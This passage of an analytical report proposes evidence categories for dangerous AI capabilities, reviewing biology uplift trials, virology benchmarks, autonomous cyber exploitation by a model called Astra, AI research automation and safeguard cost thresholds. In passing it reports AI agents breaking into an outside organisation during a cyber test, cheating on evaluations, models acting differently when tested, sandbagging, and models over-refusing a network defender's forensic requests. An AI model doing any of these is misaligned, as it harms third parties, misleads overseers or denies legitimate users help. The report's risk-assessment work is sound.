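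Amazon's trial was much larger and found less evidence of improvement. It had 527 participants across four types of weapon, about 140 of them in biology, and the experts who scored the plans did not know which participants had used the model. Amazon decided in advance to count an improvement only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people planned with the model from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. The biology results did not meet this standard, although experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better for 19% of the assisted biology plans.

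Requiring an effect to pass several tests makes a false alarm less likely but a real effect easier to miss. So the two companies' results may differ because Anthropic had a more capable model, Amazon had a stricter rule, or the companies scored the plans differently. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from different types of study.

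The meaning of a trial's result also depends on the comparison group. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared the company's new model, Beam, with an existing model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet alone. This is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam would make matters worse. But if both models gave a novice a great deal of help, the trial would show no uplift, so it is weak evidence of whether Beam is hazardous. The result was also not statistically significant.

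Zhang and colleagues used problems with correct answers instead of plans. They gave 57 novices difficult biology tasks to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with only the internet got about 5% right, and those who also had AI models got just over 17%. The paper describes the second group as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of right to wrong answers. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with the models. This is still a large improvement, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, makes chance an unlikely explanation.

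The exception was a virology design task, on which novices scored about the same with and without AI. The researchers had given everyone the paper describing the underlying method, and they suspect the models would otherwise have helped mainly by finding and explaining it.

### The laboratory trial

None of these studies shows whether a novice could do the physical work. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, and found no uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well. If there had been four people in each group, the result could have been statistically significant only if everyone with the model had succeeded and everyone without it had failed.

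Hong and colleagues ran the first large trial of this kind between June and August 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from a genetic sequence. The models ran without their safety filters. The researchers who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

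The main outcome was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had expected about 40% with AI and 19% without it.

With so few successes, the trial could not settle the matter. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. For a standard comparison with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

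7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. Detecting a rise from 6% to 21% takes about 80 people in each group, which is close to what the trial had. Detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% takes about 350.

Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. About 69% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days earlier. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but that count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who drops out early is missing from all the later ones. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible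 range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend.

One explanation for the weak result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reanalyzes the participants' conversations and notebooks and suggests that bad advice was also to blame. It looks at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments on a computer before doing anything by hand.

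The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of the group completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. The rate for an average novice may be lower, because the people who spotted the models' mistakes were perhaps also better in the laboratory.

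In a November 2026 analysis, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Their finding is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but it can't replace one. Nobody appears to have published a large laboratory trial with 2026 models.

Researchers also don't yet know whether a trial like this overstates or understates the danger, according to a post by one of the trial's co-authors (METR, 2026). It could overstate the danger because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. But it could understate the danger because an attacker might spend more than eight weeks on the work and become better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

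A trial with novices also can't show how much AI helps skilled groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that these groups may gain less from AI in relative terms, because they start from a higher level, but that a small gain by such a group could matter more.

### Where the parallel with human cancer studies fails

Cancer researchers can count actual cancer cases, but confounding is a constant worry because they cannot assign people to smoke. AI researchers can randomly assign people to use a model, which deals with confounding far better than most cancer studies can, but they have to measure something other than the harm itself.

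A panel that asked only IARC's questions about chance, bias and confounding would overrate a large, well-run trial of an unrealistic task. It would also need to ask how close the task came to the harmful one. By that standard, the biological trials provide limited evidence. Zhang and colleagues can rule out chance for work on a computer, but the results of the one large laboratory trial are consistent with both a substantial effect and no effect.

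Even sufficient evidence of uplift would not show how much the risk had grown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Question sets and agent tasks

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team over a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Developers can't run a trial like this for every release, so most of the evidence about a new model comes from tests that need no human participants.

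The best-known benchmark in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its 322 questions describe problems that come up in virology laboratories, often with a photograph, and ask the test-taker to select every correct statement from a list. A partly correct answer earns no credit. Someone who guessed at random on five statements would get all of them right about 3% of the time.

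Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, even though they had the internet and answered questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts. When Zhang and colleagues gave questions from the test to novices, those with only the internet scored 5.1%, little better than guessing, while novices with AI models scored 27.7%, above the experts' average.

Models had improved further by April 2026, when SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that the model beat every human expert's score on its knowledge tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same two months later. It scored about 54% on the virology test without extra tools. On a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, it scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

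SecureBio also set agent tasks, which require a model to plan and carry out a long piece of work. GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and its versions averaged 82% of the originals' performance. SecureBio's scientists found that the model could meaningfully help experts but still needed a person's judgement.

Leaked answers can inflate a score, and poor prompting can lower it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) shows the effect of poor prompting. It gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked which experiment to run next. The best agents met only about 41% of the criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. The 41% score may therefore be right for what a novice could get from the agents, but too low for an expert who knows what hint to give. A model may also detect that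 it is being tested and behave differently.

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them or show a meaningful limit to what they can do. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that most published biology tests had become saturated within about two years. The virology test was an exception at the time. It can still distinguish between models, but they have long since outscored its human experts.

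### What the tests measure

Ho and Berg examined the biological testing of eight AI companies and concluded that it did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Four of the companies had published nothing about any such tests, and the others often gave too little detail for outsiders to interpret the scores. The tests also didn't measure hands-on skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory, which sceptics consider the main obstacles. Ho and Berg considered low scores reassuring but high scores ambiguous.

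SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts nearly all of these faults but still defends the tests. It ranks evidence in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of models, trials with people, and actual incidents. Tests are weaker evidence than a good trial but stronger than argument alone, and developers can run them on every new model for a fraction of a trial's cost. SecureBio calls small trials "hardly better than anecdata" and counts only Active Site's as large enough. It argues that people who dismiss tests altogether are demanding better evidence than the field can afford at the rate companies release models.

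The two sides differ mainly on how much a high score should change anyone's mind. Both think a low score is stronger evidence than a high one, and both want more laboratory trials. Ho and Berg even thought Anthropic had been largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

The laboratory trial gives some support to both arguments. More than half of the novices with only the internet managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge. This supports the argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. But the same models that outscored virologists on written tests did not clearly help novices finish the whole sequence of tasks, which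 is what one would expect from Ho and Berg's argument.

SecureBio's best argument has also weakened over time. Tests are most useful for ruling out a danger, which they could do while models scored below experts. Models now score above experts, so the tests can no longer rule the danger out, and someone has to work out what a high score means in practice. Harder tests such as LabBench leave models some room to improve, but LabBench's tasks come from drug discovery and genomics, and agents are graded against one laboratory's decisions, which may not have been the only good choices.

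SecureBio proposes to solve this by calibrating tests against trials. Researchers would identify where a model had failed to help people in the laboratory, then check whether a cheap test detected the same failure. If so, they could use the test to estimate the uplift from later models. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is a first step.

Until that work is further along, proxy tests are a poor match for animal studies. In animal studies, researchers observe real tumours and can check their results against known human carcinogens, while AI researchers have no confirmed cases to check their tests against. SecureBio itself compares proxy tests to *in vitro* studies, which test a drug on cells in a dish before trials in patients.

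The little calibration that exists suggests caution. On a test of molecular biology, the best model in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored 49% alone, but novices who could use such models scored only 25%, so they evidently did not use the models to their full ability. A panel could reasonably call the evidence sufficient for the narrow claim that models can answer expert-level questions about laboratory problems, but the same scores are limited evidence that models can help a novice make a weapon.

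### Component skills and similar models

Sometimes nobody has tested the whole capability, but testers know a lot about its parts. A panel could then list the skills a harmful project requires and ask which of them the model has.

Improvements on individual steps can be a misleading guide to the chance of completing a whole project. As an invented example, suppose that a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance becomes 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so a modest improvement at every step makes success about two and a half times as likely. But if the model helps greatly with four steps and the novice still has no chance at the fifth, the overall chance is zero. To infer a capability from skills, a panel therefore needs to know which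 steps are hardest, and the experts disagree about that.

The other approach is to reason from a similar model, which is often all a panel would have in the first weeks after a release. This can work well. For example, anyone who had seen GPT-5.5's scores in April 2026 could have predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would also beat the experts. Skills tend to carry over from a model to its successor, but a developer can remove some of them, as Amazon tried to do for radiological weapons.

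Similarity between tasks is a weaker guide when the tasks are in different subjects. METR notes that many test scores rise and fall together across subjects, but in Amazon's trial one model gave material uplift in the radiological scenario and no material uplift in the biological or nuclear ones. A panel that extrapolated from the radiological result to the other two, or from those two to the radiological one, would have been wrong.

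This stream corresponds to IARC's mechanistic evidence, but it has a weaker basis. IARC's ten key characteristics come from studying agents already known to cause cancer in people. Nobody has a list of models known to have helped cause a biological attack, so the skills such models share can't be identified. The class route has a similar weakness, because retraining can change a model's properties, unlike those of a chemical class such as the aromatic amines. For biological misuse this evidence is limited, because testers have shown many of the skills separately but nobody has shown them working together when a novice uses the model.

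### Real incidents

No publicly known biological attack involved essential help from AI, so the evidence from incidents is inadequate. As in IARC's classifications, "inadequate" doesn't mean that the hazard is absent.

Even an actual incident might not settle the question, because investigators would have to show that the attack would have failed without the model. This would be difficult to prove if, as SecureBio expects, the first offenders were already almost capable of an attack and got a little help. SecureBio points out that the investigations of the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, took years.

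A cancer panel would have a similar problem with a single patient, since one case has no comparison group. But AI investigators might have better records of exposure. Epidemiologists often have to estimate what people were exposed to decades ago, while an AI company may have a complete record of what its model told a suspect. Investigators could also find failed attempts and near misses in those records, which would count as limited evidence if the model's help was plausible but unproven. The company would have no such records for an open-weight model running on a private computer.

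Incidents are the only direct evidence of the harm itself. But a scheme that required them for its top category could not use that category until harm had already occurred. IARC's top category has no equivalent requirement, as the case of PFOA shows.

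## Assigning a category: three worked examples

After a panel grades each stream of evidence about an AI model, it needs a rule for turning the grades into a category. AI governance has no such rule, but two existing schemes provide part of one.

### Partial schemes

The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, separated well-established harms from those for which evidence was only emerging. The established harms included scams, fake intimate images, biased outputs and privacy violations. The emerging ones included large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) used the same division in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested. Because the science of testing AI is immature, they also wanted policymakers to consider historical comparisons,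 simulations and adversarial testing, as well as observed harms.

This division has no written test for moving a harm from one tier to the other. AI-enabled hacking was in the emerging tier in January 2025. A year later, the report's second edition described robust evidence for cybersecurity risks, but the tiers don't show how much evidence that change required. The emerging tier also includes both harms supported by several good experiments and harms supported mostly by theory. Both tiers describe AI in general, so a regulator can't learn anything from them about a particular model.

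OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does apply to particular models. OpenAI puts a capability in its Tracked Categories, which it tests for before major releases, if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be new, meaning that people couldn't cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria.

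Capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all the criteria go into Research Categories, where OpenAI works on better tests. Examples are autonomous replication, nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, which means performing differently on a safety test than in real use.

Most of the five criteria concern the kind of harm rather than the strength of the evidence that a model can cause it. A capability can also be in the Research Categories for reasons other than weak evidence of danger. OpenAI put nuclear weapons there partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

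OpenAI conveys how sure it is through its choice of words. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may" have reached that level. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it had. The level was Critical throughout, and only the company's certainty changed. An evidence category would record such a change with a label that could mean the same thing at every company.

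### A rule for combining the grades

The rule below is an illustration modelled on IARC's, and no public body uses it. As in IARC's scheme, strong direct evidence is enough for the top category, and weaker evidence needs support from another source.

The stream for trials with people also needs to include demonstrations, in which the model performs the real task without human guidance. Trials with people are the right direct test when the danger is that a model helps someone, and demonstrations are the equivalent when the danger is what a model can do by itself. The evidence from demonstrations is sufficient if at least two independent teams have seen the model do the whole task on real, current targets. It is limited if only one team has seen this, if the targets lacked some of their usual defences, or if the model did only part of the task. It is inadequate if the results are unreliable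 or nobody has tried a demonstration.

Three kinds of evidence can support a category below the top one:

- limited evidence from trials or demonstrations
- sufficient evidence from proxy tests, or from component skills and similar models
- limited evidence from real incidents

| Evidence | Category |
|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence from trials or demonstrations, or from real incidents | Known |
| At least two of the three supporting kinds | Probable |
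| Nobody has tested the model, but it is a close successor to one in the known or probable category | Probable |
| One of the three supporting kinds | Possible |
| None of them | Not classifiable, with a note on how thoroughly skilled testers have looked |

Proxy tests and component skills together count as one line of evidence, so a tested model can't reach "probable" on indirect evidence alone. This copies IARC's general requirement for some evidence from people or human cells. The row for close successors copies IARC's class route. The last row includes a note because IARC's Group 3 does not distinguish well-studied agents from neglected ones.

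GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient model for trying the rule because OpenAI published test results for all three capabilities considered here. The classification applies to the version with tools added and safeguards removed.

### Helping novices make biological weapons

The claim to classify is that Astra would let people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon that they could not make using only the internet.

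In trials, AI has clearly helped novices with biology tasks on a computer, but the one large laboratory trial was inconclusive, and all of the trials used earlier models. For Astra, OpenAI relied on previous laboratory studies and on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), rounded to whole numbers. The thresholds come from human experts' scores.

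| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Correcting errors in published procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra refused some of the questions, so OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper limit on the model's ability. Scored this way, Astra passed three of the four thresholds. It passed the one for tacit knowledge only because refusals counted as correct, and OpenAI thinks this test and the one on unpublished procedures may be saturated. Testing a version that doesn't refuse would have shown how much of the 90% reflected the model's actual ability.

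OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High in biology, and added that further laboratory studies might change that. This is a fair reading of the results, but it is a decision about safeguards. The proxy tests are still only limited evidence, because they don't show what a novice could do in a laboratory.

The evidence from component skills is also limited. SecureBio found that Astra narrowly beat the previous record on getting around DNA suppliers' checks, but its reviewers were unsure whether the model's best answer would work in practice. The evidence from incidents is still inadequate.

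The only supporting evidence is therefore the limited evidence from trials, and the category is "possible".

The capability could move up to "probable" if a study showed that high test scores predict success in the laboratory. It would move down to "not classifiable" only if a large laboratory trial with current models ruled out any substantial benefit, and the entry would then include a note that skilled testers had looked hard.

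Reasonable classifiers could disagree about the proxy tests. One might put Astra in "probable" because it outscores virologists on unpublished problems. Another might reply that models from mid-2025 also outscored virologists but did not clearly help novices finish the laboratory tasks. A third might exclude trials done on a computer, which would leave no evidence even for "possible".

A panel would need to classify help for experts separately. OpenAI's Critical level in biology includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI looked for signs of this with four design tests, most of them based on unpublished laboratory data, and Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them. One test required Astra to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, and the threshold was 0.60.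 OpenAI admits that thresholds for these new tests were hard to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Under the illustrative rule, this capability is "not classifiable", with a note that the developer has tested for it and that the tests are new.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, and an exploit is a working method of attack that uses a flaw. Suppose a panel begins with the fairly narrow claim that Astra can find zero-days in widely used software and build exploits for them without human guidance.

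OpenAI's best evidence comes from two tests on real products. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, then supervised for safety without offering ideas. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. In 29 hours it built an exploit that broke out of a browser's protective sandbox, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the released version's protections. Astra adapted the exploit to the released version in another 12 hours. In the other test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in an operating system and build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

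The benchmark results are less convincing by themselves. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. But in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one recalled from its training. OpenAI therefore made a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days in the process.

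Irregular, an outside company, found the same ability. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found zero-days in a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device, among other targets. It also exploited a browser, but the sandbox was switched off, so that exploit alone would not take over an ordinary user's browser.

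Two teams have now seen Astra do the whole task on real products, so the demonstrations are sufficient and the category is "known". A strict classifier might assign "probable" until a public body had repeated the result, because one team was the developer and the other worked with it. The category would also fall to "probable" if Astra's training data turned out to include descriptions of the supposedly unknown flaws.

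The flaws that AI has found outside such tests make this unlikely. According to *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, a notice from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has already found thousands of serious flaws. Astra has also found flaws, which OpenAI and Irregular have been reporting to the software's maintainers. A report doesn't prove that an attacker could use a flaw, but a fix from the maintainers is good evidence that the flaw was real.

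OpenAI's Critical level involves a much broader claim. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can build exploits "of all severity levels" for many critical systems that are hardened (given extra protection against attack). A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

The evidence for this claim is weaker. OpenAI's experts tested one browser and one operating system, which falls short of "many". Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in its hardest group.

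The strongest evidence about attacks on whole networks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It has models attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its first two ranges were small and had no defenders, and the model had access from the start. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10.

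The institute then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's news report *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. It adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

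The missing security team matters because avoiding detection is the skill in which Astra has improved least. Irregular found that Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts at evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it succeeded every time at simulated network attacks. A model that is good at breaking in but mediocre at hiding could do well on Zero Energy and still fail against an organisation with competent defenders. The AI Security Institute also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to be cautious about scores. Both the proxy tests and the evidence from component skills therefore provide only limited support for the broader claim.

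On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber tests had broken into another organisation's systems. This is better evidence than a simulation in one respect, because nobody had built the target for a test. But Astra was not involved, so the incident is only limited evidence about what Astra can do.

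The broader claim is classified as "probable" because it has two kinds of support, limited demonstrations and a limited incident. It would move up to "known" if two independent teams successfully attacked a range of fully hardened systems. It would fall to "possible" if investigators found that the July break-in had depended on an unusually weak target and provided little evidence about attacks on hardened systems.

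OpenAI's decision that Astra "meets" the Critical level amounts to calling the broader claim "known". OpenAI could defend this by saying that browsers and operating systems are among the best-protected software, so a model that can defeat both can probably defeat much else. A classifier who puts more weight on Irregular's failures would stop at "probable". Their disagreement would be about how far to generalise from two products, and more tests on the same two would do little to resolve it.

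### Automating AI research

A model that can do AI research could help build more capable models, perhaps faster than people can check them. OpenAI's framework has two levels for this capability. A model reaches High if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate the research. One sign would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

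The claim to classify here is that Astra can fully automate AI research.

OpenAI rated Astra below High in September, partly based on a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra solved 78%, more than GPT-5.6 Sol but below OpenAI's threshold. Astra also outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't show that Astra can design and run training at the largest scale. OpenAI had introduced these tests with GPT-5.6 Sol because models were nearing the top score on one older test and another included problems that no model could solve under the test conditions.

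The debugging test is the closest thing to a demonstration because it used bugs from real research. But researchers had already fixed those bugs, and research also involves choosing the question, designing the experiment and interpreting the results.

The other tests are limited proxy evidence. Their tasks are small and well defined, such as improving a small open-source model in five hours on a single processor, so they are further from a company's real research. The tests also don't measure how much faster researchers work with Astra's help.

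A model that scores high on single tasks can also fail often on long projects. If Astra had an independent 78% chance of fixing each of five bugs, it would fix all five about 29% of the time (0.78⁵). It would do better when it could notice a failure and try again.

The demonstrations are limited because Astra did only part of the work and OpenAI was testing its own model. No known incident is relevant to full automation. That leaves one kind of support, so the category is "possible".

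Better proxy tests could move the category up to "probable". Outside researchers could randomly sample whole projects, each lasting several weeks, and check whether scores on cheaper proxy tests predicted which projects agents could finish. If the scores were high and the predictions were accurate, the proxy evidence would be sufficient. An audit could move the category down to "not classifiable" if it found that the solutions to the bugs were in Astra's training data or that the marking was lenient.

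Classifiers might disagree here about whose evidence to admit. One who applied IARC's standard of public detail strictly would reject the debugging result, because the bugs come from OpenAI's private research, and call full automation "not classifiable". Another could answer that only a few companies do research at this level, so their internal tests are the best evidence anyone will get. The strict approach would keep the panel from relying on a flattering or alarming number that it could not check, but the panel might then be among the last to notice that a company had automated its research.

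### From category to risk

The table sets OpenAI's ratings of Astra in September 2026 beside the illustrative evidence categories.

| Capability | OpenAI's rating of Astra | Evidence category |
|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make a known biological weapon | High | Possible |
| Helping experts develop a new biological threat | Below Critical | Not classifiable, tested by the developer |
| Finding and exploiting zero-days in widely used software | At least High | Known |
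| Attacking many hardened systems without human help | Critical | Probable |
| Fully automating AI research | Below High | Possible |

One model can therefore fall into several categories at once, and a single label for "Astra" would hide most of what a regulator needs to know. The evidence categories also don't match OpenAI's ratings. Help for novices with biological weapons and full automation of AI research are both "possible", although OpenAI rates Astra as High in one area and below High in the other.

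The "known" category describes what Astra can do with its safeguards removed. It does not mean that the risk is large, because the risk depends heavily on who can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In the company's tests of prompts designed to get around refusals, the model refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters then check what gets through.

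Those protections work only while OpenAI controls access. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Astra, anyone could download a model with similar abilities starting sometime between January and April 2027. The evidence category would still be "known", but the risk would be much higher.

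## How much evidence each safeguard should require

An evidence category has no practical effect until a law or a company policy attaches duties to it. IARC only assigns labels and leaves the consequences to governments, which have responded very differently to the same evidence.

### What chemical laws do with a label

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires the state to keep a list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. An IARC finding is one way a chemical can get onto the list. A business with at least ten employees must warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical, but it can keep selling the product. It doesn't have to warn them about a carcinogen if lifetime exposure at that level would cause no more than one extra cancer in 100,000 people.

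Agents in Group 2B can qualify for the list if IARC found sufficient evidence in animals. The list therefore includes chemicals that IARC calls only "possibly" carcinogenic to humans. The full version of the warning still describes each carcinogen as "known to the State of California to cause cancer", so a shopper can't tell from it how strong the evidence is.

The European Union regulates known and presumed human carcinogens (Categories 1A and 1B) much more strictly than suspected ones (Category 2). It generally bans the sale of Category 1A and 1B substances to consumers and requires employers to replace them with something safer where technically possible. Regulators generally can't approve a pesticide whose active ingredient is in either category unless people's exposure would be negligible. Category 2 substances need a warning label but mostly stay on sale.

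Suppose a solvent causes tumours in two species of animal and nobody has studied exposed workers. IARC would probably put it in Group 2B, which would have no legal effect. California would require a warning, and the EU would usually ban its sale to consumers. Here, the choice of legal duty matters at least as much as the choice of category.

Automatic links between categories and duties make the law predictable, because a company that knows the category also knows what it must do. But they give the company a strong reason to contest the category, and a panel may hesitate to assign one that it knows will trigger a ban. An AI scheme would do better to have one body grade the evidence and another decide, publicly and in advance, which duties each category brings.

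### The break-even probability

Cheap safeguards should need less evidence than expensive ones, and a simple calculation shows how much less. Let *p* be the chance of the harm without the safeguard, *L* the loss if the harm happens, *r* the share of that loss that the safeguard would avert, and *C* the safeguard's cost. The safeguard is worth its cost when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *rL* gives the break-even probability:

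*p*\* = *C* ÷ (*rL*).

The table works through two invented cases in which the possible loss is $100 billion.

| | Content filter | Withheld release |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Share of the loss averted | 30% | 90% |
| Loss averted if the harm would have happened | $30 billion | $90 billion |
| Break-even probability | 0.17% | 5.6% |

The filter is worth having if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 600. Withholding the model is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1 in 18, because it averts three times as much harm as the filter but costs a hundred times as much.

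These figures compare each safeguard with doing nothing. Withholding the model costs $4.95 billion more than releasing it with the filter and would avert $60 billion more in losses, so if the filter is available, the break-even probability for withholding rises to about 8.3%. Between 5.6% and 8.3%, withholding the model is better than doing nothing but worse than releasing it with the filter. A regulator who considers only the strongest measure may therefore adopt it when the filter would be better.

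An assessment of a safeguard should include the harm it does to legitimate users. A filter that costs little to run may still do considerable harm if it turns away people defending a network. After the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, the company they had attacked had to use a Chinese model for its forensic work because American models refused too many of its requests, according to a letter from five senators published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026).

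### From evidence to probability

An evidence category concerns only whether a capability exists, but *p* is the chance that harm actually follows. The two are related by

*p* = *q* × *a*,

where *q* is the chance that the model has the capability, and *a* is the chance that someone uses it to cause the harm if it does.

If *a* is 10%, the filter is worthwhile when there is at least a 1.7% chance that the model has the capability, and withholding the model is worthwhile only when that chance is at least 56%. So weak evidence could justify the filter, but withholding the model would require fairly strong evidence.

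If *a* is only 2%, perhaps because the attack also requires rare materials, the filter is worthwhile only if *q* is at least about 8%. Withholding the model is not worthwhile at any *q*, because even proof of the capability would leave the chance of harm at 2%, below the 5.6% break-even point. The category "known" therefore can't justify a ban by itself.

Since the categories aren't probabilities, a regulator using the formula would have to judge what range of *q* is reasonable for a capability in the "possible" category, and defend that judgement. Test results can help. If a test is ten times as likely to give a positive result for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, a positive result raises a 1% chance that the model is dangerous to about 9%. But nobody has calibrated the tests for biological misuse well enough to know whether the ratio is ten or two.

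### Where the formula fails

Nobody knows *p*, but disagreement about it affects the decision only if a break-even point lies between the estimates. If one expert puts the chance of harm at 0.5% and another at 4%, their estimates differ eightfold, but the calculation supports using the filter and releasing the model under either one.

The loss may also have no clear limit. If *L* were $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output, the break-even probability for withholding the model would fall to about 1 in 18,000. If *L* were infinite, as some people would argue for human extinction, any safeguard with any chance of helping would be worth any price. That would justify both stopping all research on powerful AI and speeding it up to build better defences. For losses this large, the formula's result depends mostly on the number chosen for *L*, so a government would do better to set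 a maximum acceptable probability directly.

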